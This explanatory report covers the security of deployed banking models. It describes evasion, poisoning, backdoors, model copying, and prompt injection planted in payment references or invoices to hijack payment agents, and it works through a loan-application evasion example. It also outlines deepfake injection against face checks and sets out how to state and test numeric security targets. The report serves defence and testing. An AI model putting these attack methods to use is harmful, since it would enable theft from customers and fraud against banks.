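# Securing deployed banking models against hacking and manipulation, and what a very low intrusion probability requires

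## Which models banks deploy and how they can be attacked

A banking model is a machine-learning system whose output a bank uses to decide or act. It learns its rules from past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use these models to grant loans, stop fraudulent payments, look for money laundering, verify customers' identities, and answer customers' questions. Some banks have also begun to let language models, the technology behind chatbots, act on customers' accounts.

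Somebody can profit from a wrong output from any of these models. A bank or its supervisor may therefore want to put a number on the model's security, such as a chance of less than one in 10,000 a year that an attacker obtains a payment. Whether such a number is credible depends first on what the model reads, what the bank does with the output, and which inputs an outsider can influence.

### Five kinds of banking model

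A credit-scoring model estimates the chance that a borrower will not repay. It uses the application form, the applicant's record at a credit bureau (a company that collects repayment histories) and, for existing customers, their account transactions. A wrong estimate benefits borrowers whom the bank should have refused and gangs that borrow under invented names and disappear. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, discussed these models with 13 banks. Its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that the models mostly support a human decision, though some small retail loans are approved automatically. At some banks, human involvement meant only that staff would explain a credit decision to a customer who asked.

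Payment-fraud models score each transfer or card payment before it goes through, using the payment details, the device that sent it and the account's history. A high score raises an alert for an investigator. A low score benefits a thief who has got into a customer's account or a swindler who has talked the customer into paying. The swindler is harder to catch because the real customer sends the money from their usual phone. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that banks at the workshops mainly used models built from decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) for both credit and fraud, and used neural networks mainly for fraud.

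Money-laundering detection models analyze weeks or months of transactions across many accounts. They produce alerts, which an investigator closes or turns into a report to the authorities. A launderer's goal is to avoid triggering an alert. No victim complains to the bank, so the bank seldom learns for certain which alerts were right and almost never learns what laundering it missed.

Identity checks use a face or a voice. A remote face check usually authenticates the document, compares the face with the photograph, and tests whether a living person is in front of the camera (a liveness test). Biometric Update's *UK consumers expect banks to answer for failed identity checks, Digidentity finds* (2026) lists these three steps for one provider. A voice check compares the caller with a stored recording. An impostor who passes can open an account in another person's name or take over an existing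 one. Under UK Treasury guidance, the bank remains responsible for customer checks even when an outside provider carries them out.

Language-model assistants take in text, such as a customer's message, account details or a document, and produce text. An agent is a language model that can also call tools, so its output may change an address or move money. Anyone who can get text to an agent may gain from a wrong answer. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has noted that agents can already manage payments and investments and deal with other agents, as The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports.

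### How widely banks use them

Machado (2026) said in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a speech from the ECB's supervisory side, that more than 85% of large supervised banks use AI in some form. Far fewer appear to use it for credit scoring or fraud detection. The ten workshop banks with AI in credit scoring were about 67% of the large banks that had reported that use in production, and the ten with AI in fraud detection were about 26%, which implies totals of roughly 15 and 38 banks. Of the 110 large banks that reported for 2024, that is about one in seven for credit scoring and one in three for fraud detection.

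Surveys that include pilots and newer firms give higher figures. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 58% of industry respondents worldwide were piloting or already using AI for fraud detection, 54% for credit-risk modelling and 74% for customer support.

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed UK financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 86% of 196 firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024, and 80% already deployed agents. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the 2024 and 2026 surveys had different respondents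 and questions, that most detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, and that the results describe only the participating firms.

In Hong Kong, by contrast, 13% of financial institutions used agents in a January to July 2026 survey, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* (2026). The gap between 80% and 13% is probably too wide to reflect differences in practice alone, and the two surveys may well have counted different things as agents. The low UK figures matter more to a security assessor because few banks let an agent start a payment, which leaves little operating history for estimating how often such an agent fails under attack.

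### One transfer, from data to decision

In an invented example, a customer's phone app sends £900 at 23:40 to a payee the account has never paid before. The raw data are the amount, the time, the payee, the free-text reference and some details of the device and network. A thief with the customer's password chooses nearly all of these and can imitate some of the device details.

The bank's software then computes features, which are the model's numerical inputs, such as the payment amount divided by the account's average payment over 90 days, or the number of new payees this week. An outsider can change these only indirectly, by building up a history on the account, but someone who has broken into the database that stores them can edit them directly.

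The model computes a score from the features. An attacker can target the model file, the software libraries around it, or the supplier of either. Most banks in the workshops had built their own credit and fraud models, but cloud companies often hosted them.

Next the bank compares the score with a threshold. Suppose the score is an accurate probability *p* that the payment is fraudulent, *L* is the loss if a fraud goes through, and *c* is the cost of stopping an honest payment. Stopping the payment is worthwhile when *p* × *L* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently when *p* is above *c* / (*c* + *L*). If *c* is £30, the threshold is about 3% for a £900 payment and 25% for a £90 payment. If a thief split the £900 into ten equal payments, each would be much less likely to be stopped, unless one of the model's features counts recent payments. Real thresholds also depend on how many alerts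 investigators can handle in a day.

The bank now sends the payment, holds it for an investigator or blocks it. The attacker sees which happens and learns a little from it. If an investigator phones, the attacker may also try to deceive them.

Weeks later, the bank labels the transfer as fraud if a complaint or an investigator has identified it as such, and as legitimate otherwise. It then retrains the model on the labelled records, so fraud that nobody reports or finds enters the training data as legitimate. None of the workshop banks let a deployed model keep learning by itself, so an attacker's examples have no effect until the next retraining. Staff may find them before then if they look closely enough.

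### The attacks by name

The usual vocabulary for attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates predictive systems, such as fraud scores, from generative ones, such as language models. It sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to break the availability of the service, the integrity of its outputs or the privacy of its data, and adds misuse for generative systems. Most of the money to be made is in attacks on integrity, though a thief could also benefit from stalling a fraud model at the right moment.

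Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it, without changing the model itself. The attacker looks for a payment, a face or a form whose score falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the model learns something useful to the attacker. In the "clean-label" variant, the attacker does not control the labels. This variant fits banks well because their labels come from investigators and complaints. Vassilev and colleagues also classify direct tampering with the model's parameters (the internal numbers set during training) as poisoning.

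A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. To plant one by poisoning, the attacker adds a pattern to some training examples. The attacker later activates the backdoor by putting the same pattern into a live input. A model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary accuracy test because ordinary data do not contain the trigger.

In model copying, which NIST's taxonomy lists as model extraction, an attacker sends queries to a model, records the answers and uses them to train an imitation, called a surrogate model. The attacker can then practise other attacks on the surrogate in private.

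An attacker can use a model's outputs to infer data about the customers in its training set. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given person's record was in that set. If the model was trained only on defaulted loans, confirming this would reveal that the person had defaulted. In reconstruction, the attacker recovers the contents of records.

Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models. The attacker supplies text that the model reads as data but follows as an instruction. The attacker can type this text into the conversation (direct injection) or place it in something the model will read later, such as an invoice or the reference line of an incoming payment (indirect injection).

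Some cryptographic schemes can be proved secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that most defences are supported only by experience. Any claim that an attack is very unlikely to succeed must therefore rest on evidence about the particular system.

### Intrusion and manipulation

Intrusion is unauthorised access to the model or to the systems, data and credentials around it. Manipulation is getting a wrong output or action through channels the attacker is allowed to use. A fraudster who holds a genuine account and sends only valid transfers, each a little under the threshold, is manipulating the model without intruding. A firewall would not block the transfers, because every login is correct and every message is well formed.

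NIST's taxonomy covers attacks on the model and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity. That division is sensible for researchers, but a bank has to defend against both, because an attacker can get the same result as most of the attacks NIST names by compromising the platform instead.

| Attack | Through permitted channels | After a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Keep each transfer small and ordinary-looking | Edit the stored history behind the features |
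| Poisoning | Run accounts whose frauds nobody reports | Change labels in the training database |
| Backdoor | Repeat an odd payment pattern until the model learns it as safe | Replace the model file, at the bank or its supplier |
| Model copying | Send queries and train a surrogate | Download the model |
| Inference of customers' data | Compare the model's answers on chosen records | Read the records |
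| Prompt injection | Write an instruction in a payment reference | Plant one in the bank's internal documents |

A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, therefore provides evidence for the right-hand column but hardly any for the middle one. The two risks are also linked, because a thief who downloads the fraud model once can work out in their own time which transfers will pass, and then needs only a customer's ordinary access.

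Attacks that use stolen customer passwords are hard to classify as either hacking or manipulation, because the thief has broken into an account but reaches the fraud model exactly as the customer would. A bank that reports a probability of intrusion has to state whether it counts these cases, since they may outnumber all the others.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's structure. Few real fraudsters know this much, but testers assume it to measure the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues also put adaptive attackers, who know the defences too, in this category. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, and may know the type of model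 but not its parameters, or know which features the bank computes. Vassilev and colleagues single out knowledge of the features as an important assumption in finance.

Former employees, suppliers' staff and anyone who can study a supplier's product as a client are well placed to mount grey-box attacks. Lewis Silkin reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the UK survey and 53% of those that firms rated most material. Among the responding firms, 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. A bank may therefore have only grey-box knowledge of a model it buys, and an insider at the supplier may know more about the model's weak points than the people responsible for its decisions.

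### Why bank records are not images

Much of the research on evasion began with images, and its standard definition suits them. Given an input *x* with correct label *y* and a model *f*, the attacker looks for an altered input *x′* within a small distance ε of *x* such that *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*. The small distance makes sense for images because every pixel in a photograph can change slightly and a person will still see the same face.

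An attacker has much less freedom to alter a bank record than an image. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies of attacks on data in rows and columns, describes the constraints. The attacker cannot change some fields, such as a date of birth. Other fields accept only certain values, and some depend on each other, such as total debt, which has to equal the mortgage plus the card debt. Distance between records is also no longer a meaningful measure of similarity, since switching "employed" to "unemployed" alters one field but makes the applicant a different risk. Image attacks can also fail on decision trees, because many of these attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change in the input most changes the output, and a tree's output changes in jumps, which leaves no useful gradient to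 follow.

Features that summarise past behaviour are even harder for an attacker to change. Suppose the account in the example had made 60 payments in 90 days, averaging £40. The £900 transfer is then 22.5 times the average. To bring that ratio down to 5, the thief would first have to raise the average to £180 by making 70 extra payments of £300, a total of £21,000, and the model would score each of those payments too. This protects the victim of a stolen password fairly well, but it is much less effective against a gang that opened the account itself and can send the same £300 round its own accounts for three months.

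Black-box methods need answers to many queries, though typically fewer than 1,000, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can easily send that many to an online image service. At a bank, each query may be a real payment from a real account, the attacker learns only whether the payment went through, and the bank may close the account after a few refusals. An attacker can avoid many of those queries by using a surrogate model, if it resembles the bank's model closely enough.

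Even with these obstacles, a test that tries only small changes can miss a large, profitable one. A fraudster doesn't need to keep *x′* close to *x*; the altered payment only has to go through and still be worth having.

The obstacles also don't help protect models that process faces, voices and free text. The older methods apply more directly there, and crude methods may be enough. In the second half of 2020, the US identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for state benefit agencies, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The people responsible wore masks, used deepfakes (AI-generated likenesses) or held up pictures of other people.

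## What a security standard requires, and how to state one as a number

When a bank calls a model secure, it may mean that the model meets a process standard or an outcome standard. A process standard prescribes steps for staff to follow, such as listing every model, having an independent person check each one, testing before release, and keeping records. An outcome standard limits how often attacks may succeed and specifies how to measure this, for example no more than one wrong acceptance in 10,000 face comparisons.

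A bank can complete every step of a process standard and still run a model that a patient fraudster can fool. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues complained that the official security levels of the time reflected how extensive a system's safeguards were, and that a buyer could not tell from the level how well the system would resist attack. Supervisors still have practical reasons to prefer process standards. An examiner can read a validation report in an afternoon, while confirming a very low attack success rate can take more tests than a bank could ever run.

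"Less than one chance in 10,000 a year" is a claim about an outcome. None of the main rules for banking models contains such a figure, so a bank that makes the claim has to supply its own definition and evidence.

### The US guidance of April 2026

In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced the guidance on model risk that large US banks had worked with since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, contains the full text. The OCC's Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), summarises the guidance for national banks, which the OCC supervises.

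Under the guidance, a bank validates a model by examining its design, assumptions and data, and by comparing its outputs with what later happened ("outcomes analysis"). It keeps monitoring the model as products, customers and markets change. The people who challenge the model should have the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed.

None of this requires anyone to simulate an attack. Suppose a fraud model caught 95% of last year's known fraud. In outcomes analysis, that figure counts in the model's favour, but last year's thieves may not have practised on a copy of the model, and the figure excludes frauds that nobody noticed.

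Parts of the text would still help a security assessor. The regulators want banks to consider risks that several models share through common data or methods, and to validate a supplier's model even if the supplier withholds the code. They also accept that a bank may urgently need a model before anyone has validated it, and say the bank should then limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. A fraud team that replaces its model during an attack might well be in that position.

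The regulators wrote that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of models. The law firm Davis Polk considers this a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), questions how much freedom banks have gained, because examiners can still ask how a bank tests and challenges its AI.

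The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators called novel and rapidly evolving. It also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. As a result, it can cover only part of a system. For example, a language-model agent might prepare payments, with a fixed rule releasing those under $50 at once and a decision-tree model scoring larger ones for fraud. The guidance covers only the fraud model, which an attacker can avoid by fooling the agent into sending $45.

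### What supervisors asked about agents

The regulators promised in April to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request invites comments and imposes no rules. The request was still only a plan on 12 June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and on 9 July, according to the consultancy CRA (2026). It does not appear to have come out by the end of November. The FDIC did publish its own request that mentions agentic AI, but it is about how the agency examines banks' IT, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

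A Reuters report based on unnamed sources, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), says that by October examiners from all three regulators were questioning banks directly about AI agents. They asked what limits banks place on agents, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, and whether the bank can reconstruct an agent's decisions afterwards. They also asked what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how the bank would shut an autonomous system down. The sources said the regulators were still gathering information and had not begun telling banks what to do. The agencies declined to comment. One source said euro-area supervisors were asking banks to map their use of AI and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way.

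An assessor learns more when a bank answers these questions with measurements than when it describes its controls. For example, suppose an agent can send 20 payments a minute of up to £500 each, and staff took six minutes to stop it in the last drill. A hijacked agent could then send up to 20 × 6 × £500 = £60,000 while staff were trying to stop it, plus whatever it sent before anyone noticed.

On 4 November the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. US federal agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI, following an executive order. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, so it covers much of what the April guidance left out, but only for banks that the OCC supervises. It creates no requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

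Examiners are to judge a system by the harm it could do and how much it does without a person. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) says payment agents and systems that release fraud holds are likely to get closer attention. The OCC says a simple agent that can start transactions may be a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers, and the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the top one, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The framework does not set fixed controls for any tier.

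The November framework comes much closer to security testing than the April guidance. It covers prompt injection, poisoning and model extraction, and National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that such attacks may not require a conventional network break-in. Examiners may look for evidence from adversarial tests and red teams (testers who act as attackers). But the framework creates no requirements, so it does not oblige a bank to keep the attack success rate (the share of test attacks that achieve their goal) below any particular figure.

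The OCC's most useful advice for anyone who wants to state a security standard as a number is to describe an agent's boundaries "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). For example, a tester can try to make an agent break the rule "Pays only payees that the customer has approved, up to £500 a day", whereas "Helps customers pay their bills" sets no specific limit to test.

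### The EU, the UK and Singapore

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to defend a model against the attacks in NIST's taxonomy. It requires "high-risk" systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their protection must include measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act does not set a maximum attack success rate. What counts as "appropriate" depends largely on technical standards and argument.

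The Act exempts AI that detects financial fraud from the high-risk category. This makes some sense, because the category exists mainly to protect people's safety and rights, and a refused loan affects those rights more obviously than a fraud alert does. But it also means that Article 15 does not apply to the model that criminals have the most direct reason to attack. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has also given lenders longer to comply, moving the date for credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

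The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers a bank's information technology in general, including fraud models. Banks must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Banks selected by the authorities must also undergo a threat-led penetration test, normally every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. DORA doesn't specify how often an attack may succeed. A bank that also wants evidence on manipulation must include it in the scope of the test.

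In the UK, the Bank of England's supervisory arm set out five principles for managing model risk in its statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk, covering generative AI and agents, for all the financial institutions it regulates. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it, and apply controls from development to retirement. Neither regulator sets a maximum probability of successful attack for a model. A bank's board can set one when it decides how much model risk to accept.

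### Identity checks, where standards do have numbers

Biometric checks are the exception. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for logging in without passwords, certifies components such as a phone's fingerprint or face sensor after laboratory tests. The first edition of its biometric requirements allowed a component to accept a stranger in at most 1 in 10,000 attempts, reject the right person in at most 3 in 100, and accept any one type of fake, such as a printed photograph or a mask, in at most 20 in 100. FIDO has since revised the requirements, so an assessor should look up the edition named on the certificate.

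The laboratory needed 245 people for the test with strangers. They make 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs, about three times the 10,000 in the limit, and a much smaller test could hardly show that the error rate was that low. The pairs overlap, since each person appears in 244 of them, so one person whose face the software confuses with many others could account for most of the errors. A different group of 245 might have nobody like that.

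A thief who finds a phone and tries his own face can have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of unlocking it if the component is to pass, but the limit for a thief with a mask of the owner is 1 in 5, which is 2,000 times higher. If he brought five masks, each with an independent 20% chance, all five would fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so he would get in about two times out of three unless the phone locked him out first. A supplier who advertises "1 in 10,000" is quoting the figure for a thief who uses his own face.

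ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing defences against fakes, governs how a laboratory measures and reports these results. Testers report the error rate for each type of fake separately, because an average over many crude fakes could hide one that works every time. The standard has no pass mark, so a supplier's claim to comply with it may mean only that a laboratory ran the test correctly. The bank still has to ask what the error rate was, for which fakes, and over how many attempts.

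These tests cover only attacks in which the attacker holds something up to a sensor. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the phone's camera and feeds in a video, either by installing software that imitates the camera or by altering the bank's app. The video can be a deepfake of the customer made from photographs found online, and some tools generate it live, so that the face turns or blinks on request.

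A low false-match rate against strangers gives little assurance against deepfakes, because testers measure it with faces that nobody chose or altered to resemble the target. A more accurate comparison may even accept a good deepfake more reliably, because the deepfake looks like the customer. Tests with masks and photographs are also insufficient. Many defences against those fakes rely on traces of a physical object, such as the edge of the paper, screen glare or a lack of depth, which an injected video need not contain. The ISO/IEC 30107 series covers only attacks at the sensor. A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection, and a bank that opens accounts remotely also needs an attack success rate from that kind of test.

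The attacker has tampered only with his own phone, so this is manipulation, and a count of break-ins to the bank's systems would not include it.

### How to write the claim

A face sensor's limits mean something because the test behind them fixes who is trying, with what, and what counts as success. A claim about a banking model needs the same detail. Take an invented bank with a payments agent that reads customers' messages and invoices and can send money. The bank announces that the agent is "secure to one in 10,000". Nobody could prove this right or wrong. A security claim that people could argue about would be more like this:

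> There is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that, at least once in 2027, outsiders will cause the payments agent to send money that the account holder did not authorise. The outsiders may hold genuine accounts and may know the agent's supplier and general design. The claim assumes that they have no help from staff, spend at most £20,000 on any one attempt, and make no more than 1,000 serious attempts in the year. It covers the agent, its tools and the payment checks behind it, in the versions released in December 2026. The bank is 95% confident in the claim.

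The event counted here is money leaving an account. The bank could have chosen an earlier event, such as the agent issuing a forbidden payment instruction that a later check blocks. That happens more often, so testers can measure it with fewer attempts, and it gives warning before anyone loses money. The OCC's framework is closer to this earlier measure, since an examiner may treat any action outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. A bank would benefit from tracking both events separately, because a low rate of lost money may be due entirely to the payment checks rather than to the agent.

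The word "authorise" also excludes payments that a swindler talks a customer into approving, because the account holder has authorised them. The event does occur if a thief logs in with a stolen password and gives the agent ordinary instructions, even though the thief hasn't fooled the agent. The bank may have good reasons to define the event differently, but it has to tell readers which definition it uses.

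The assumed limits on the attacker are the easiest part of a security claim to abuse. Almost any agent would look safe against an attacker who can spend only £200 and knows nothing about its design. The limits should describe people who might plausibly attack this bank, including a former employee of the supplier. Any attack the claim leaves out, such as one with inside help, still needs a separate estimate in the bank's risk assessment.

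The versions matter because a supplier may change the language model mid-year. Evidence about December's version then supports the claim only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one under attack, and somebody has to check this.

Confidence is a separate number from the probability in the claim. The 1 in 10,000 describes how often attackers would get lucky if the bank has understood its system correctly. The 95% describes how sure the bank is that it has. A reader who sees only the first number can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose the bank is 99% sure that the yearly probability is 1 in 10,000, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it has missed something and the true figure is 1 in 10. The overall probability is then

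0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900, eleven times the target. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt, and better defences against the attacks that the bank already knows about would hardly reduce it.

### From a yearly target to a single attempt

Testers run attempts, not years, so the yearly target has to become a target per attempt. Let *p* be the probability that one serious attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* attempts all have the same chance and do not affect each other, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that at least one succeeds is what remains:

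*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The payments agent faces 1,000 serious attempts a year, and the bank wants *P* to be at most 0.0001. Solving for *p* gives 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(1/1,000), almost exactly 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million. When *n* × *p* is far below 1, *P* is nearly equal to *n* × *p*, so for targets this small the bank can divide the yearly target by the number of attempts.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
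|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% (the target) |

Even an agent that resists 999 attacks out of 1,000 would more likely than not lose money to an attacker at this bank within the year. Its failure rate would have to be 10,000 times lower to meet the target.

Real attempts differ in skill and affect each other, so the formula is a simplification. However the attempts are related, the chance of at least one success is never more than the sum of their individual chances, so the bank meets its target if that sum is at most 1 in 10,000. But one good attacker can exceed that limit alone. If 999 attempts have no chance and the last comes from someone with a 1% chance, the yearly probability is 1%, a hundred times the target. An average success rate over a thousand mostly mediocre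 attacks would not reveal this person, so the bank's choice of testers matters a great deal.

The yearly probability of at least one success is the same whether attackers would steal one payment or a thousand, which matters when attempts succeed together. Suppose there is 1 chance in 10,000 that the agent has a flaw that lets all 1,000 of a year's attempts through, and otherwise none succeeds. The probability of at least one success is still 1 in 10,000, but the expected number of successful attacks is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 a year if nobody stops them, compared with 0.0001 when the attempts are independent. A bank that uses this probability should therefore also state how much it could lose before it stops the agent.

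If a supervisor oversaw 10,000 banks that each ran such an agent and met the target, the expected number of banks with a successful attack would be 10,000 × 0.0001, or one a year. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one such bank in a given year would be 63%. If all the banks bought the same agent from the same supplier, the average could still be one a year, but there might be many years with no successful attacks and then one in which thousands of banks were successfully attacked together. Each bank could correctly report the same 1 in 10,000 probability in either case.

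The target depends on what counts as an "attempt". If the bank sets a target of 1 in 10 million for a whole campaign by one attacker, and a campaign involves 50 messages to the agent, then the target per message is about 1 in 500 million. A tester who sends single messages and compares the result with 1 in 10 million has made the test 50 times too easy.

### Why effort may be a better unit than time

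A claim about the probability of intrusion per year depends partly on a forecast of how many attempts attackers will make. The bank can count the attempts it noticed last year, but it does not control how many come next year. If each attempt has a 1 in 10 million chance of succeeding against an agent, the yearly probability is 0.01% with 1,000 attempts and 1% with 100,000, even if the agent stays the same.

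Littlewood and colleagues saw this difficulty in 1993, when they set out to apply the methods of reliability engineering to security. The time a machine runs before it fails is a natural measure of reliability, but they doubted that time would work as well for security. A year without attacks shows almost nothing about a system's strength, and an attacker may prepare for months before connecting to the target for ten minutes. They proposed measuring the effort attackers spend before a breach, including money, skill and equipment as well as hours. They also thought the measure had to account for the attacker's reward in some way, and they presented the whole approach as tentative, with many questions open.

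Suppose a serious attempt on the payments agent costs £500 in accounts, tools and labour. At the bank's target of 1 success in 10 million attempts, attackers would spend £5 billion on average for each success. If the agent can send at most £10,000 before a check stops it, an attacker who cares only about profit breaks even when the chance of success is 5% (£500 / £10,000). Profit-seekers would therefore give up long before the agent met the bank's target, so the number of attempts depends partly on how weak the agent looks. An attacker who wants to embarrass the bank or disrupt payments would not make this calculation.

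The price of an attempt can also fall sharply. If better AI tools cut it from £500 to £5, the same £500,000 of criminal spending buys 100,000 attempts instead of 1,000. Supervisors were already worried in October about AI-assisted attacks on banks. The bank would have to revise a claim stated in pounds, just as it would a yearly claim, but it could at least see which part had changed, because it had estimated the price of an attempt separately from its chance of success.

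There is no settled way to add up effort. An hour from an expert on language models is worth more than an hour from a beginner, and knowledge carries over between attempts, so the second £500 may achieve more than the first. Once somebody finds a message that works and sells it, the next success costs very little. A test report can still include the testers' hours, their skills, their access to the system and what they spent. Without those details, "no successful attacks" could mean that specialists tried for a month or that someone spent an afternoon trying old, known attacks.

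## Testing the model against altered inputs and repeated queries

An evasion test on a credit or fraud model starts with records that the model correctly stopped, such as applications from people who later defaulted. The tester looks for altered versions that the model would let through. Records that the model originally missed don't count towards the attack success rate, because they got through without an attack.

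### The steps of an evasion test

The tester first lists the model's input fields, who controls each one and what it costs to change. For a loan, the list might look like this:

| Field | Who controls it | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated income | Applicant | Nothing, unless the bank asks for payslips |
| Loan amount and term | Applicant | A smaller loan, or more interest |
| Purpose of the loan | Applicant | Nothing |
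| Existing debts, missed payments | Credit bureau | Months of repayments, or a break-in |
| The bank's own internal scores | Bank | A break-in |

The tester then needs a model to search on, either the bank's own model for a white-box test or a surrogate like the one an outsider would have to build. A program searches for a change that moves the score across the threshold, and the tester checks that the altered record could still exist. Finally, the tester submits the record to the real model, with the bank's feature software and fixed rules switched on, and counts the attack as a success only if it works there.

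In symbols, let *x* be the original record, *x′* the altered one, *s*(*x′*) its risk score, *t* the score above which the bank refuses, and *c*(*x*, *x′*) the cost of the change. The attacker's problem is to

minimise *c*(*x*, *x′*)

subject to *s*(*x′*) ≤ *t*, *x′* ∈ *F*, and *x′ⱼ* = *xⱼ* for every field *j* that the attacker cannot change,

where *F* is the set of records that could exist. If getting through is worth *G* to the attacker, the attack pays only when its lowest cost is below *G*. Most published tests leave money out and let each field move by at most some fixed amount ε after rescaling. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, a set of tests for fraud and credit models, call their own ε a first-order stress test and recommend budgets based on money and profit for future work.

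### A loan worked by hand

Suppose a lender estimates the chance of default as *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where

*z* = −3 + 0.5*M* + 4*R*

*M* is the number of missed payments on the applicant's bureau record and *R* is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income. The lender refuses anyone with *p* above 20%, which means *z* above −1.386.

An applicant earns £2,500 a month, has missed one payment and already pays £400 a month on other debts. She wants to borrow £15,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month, so the monthly instalment would be £498. That gives *R* = 898 / 2,500 = 0.359, *z* = −1.06 and *p* = 26%. She would be approved only if *R* were 0.278 or lower.

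| Change | *R* | Chance of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.359 | 26% | Refuse |
| State an income of £3,230 | 0.278 | Just under 20% | Approve |
| Take 60 months instead of 36 | 0.293 | 21% | Refuse |
| Take 60 months and state £2,640 | 0.278 | Just under 20% | Approve |

Suppose the lender estimates an applicant's income at £2,500 and asks for payslips only when the stated income is more than 10% above that, and a good forgery costs £300. Overstating income by 29% then costs the applicant £300, while overstating it by 5.6% and choosing a longer loan term costs nothing up front. The longer term adds about £2,080 in interest, which doesn't matter to someone who never intends to repay. A tester who changed one field at a time would miss this cheapest attack because it changes both the income and the term.

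The tester also has to separate the effect of deception from the effect of an honest choice. A longer term lowers the monthly burden, and with that term and her true income, this applicant's estimated risk would be 21%. Misstating her income lowers the estimate by only about one percentage point. The rest of the drop comes from the longer term, which the lender offers everyone.

A careless search could treat the instalment as an independent field and cut it to £296 without changing the amount, rate or term. No loan could have that combination of figures, and the bank's software would reject the record or recalculate the instalment.

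### Keeping the record possible during the search

Many tests let the search for successful attacks change any field and discard the impossible records afterwards. Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of this shortcut by attacking a small neural network, to which they had full access, on about 26,800 test loans from the US lending platform Lending Club. After they discarded impossible records, an average of only 3.7 successful attacks per run remained. The search found 2,071 when it had to recalculate the instalment after every step, and 2,832 when it also had to leave alone the fields that a borrower cannot change.

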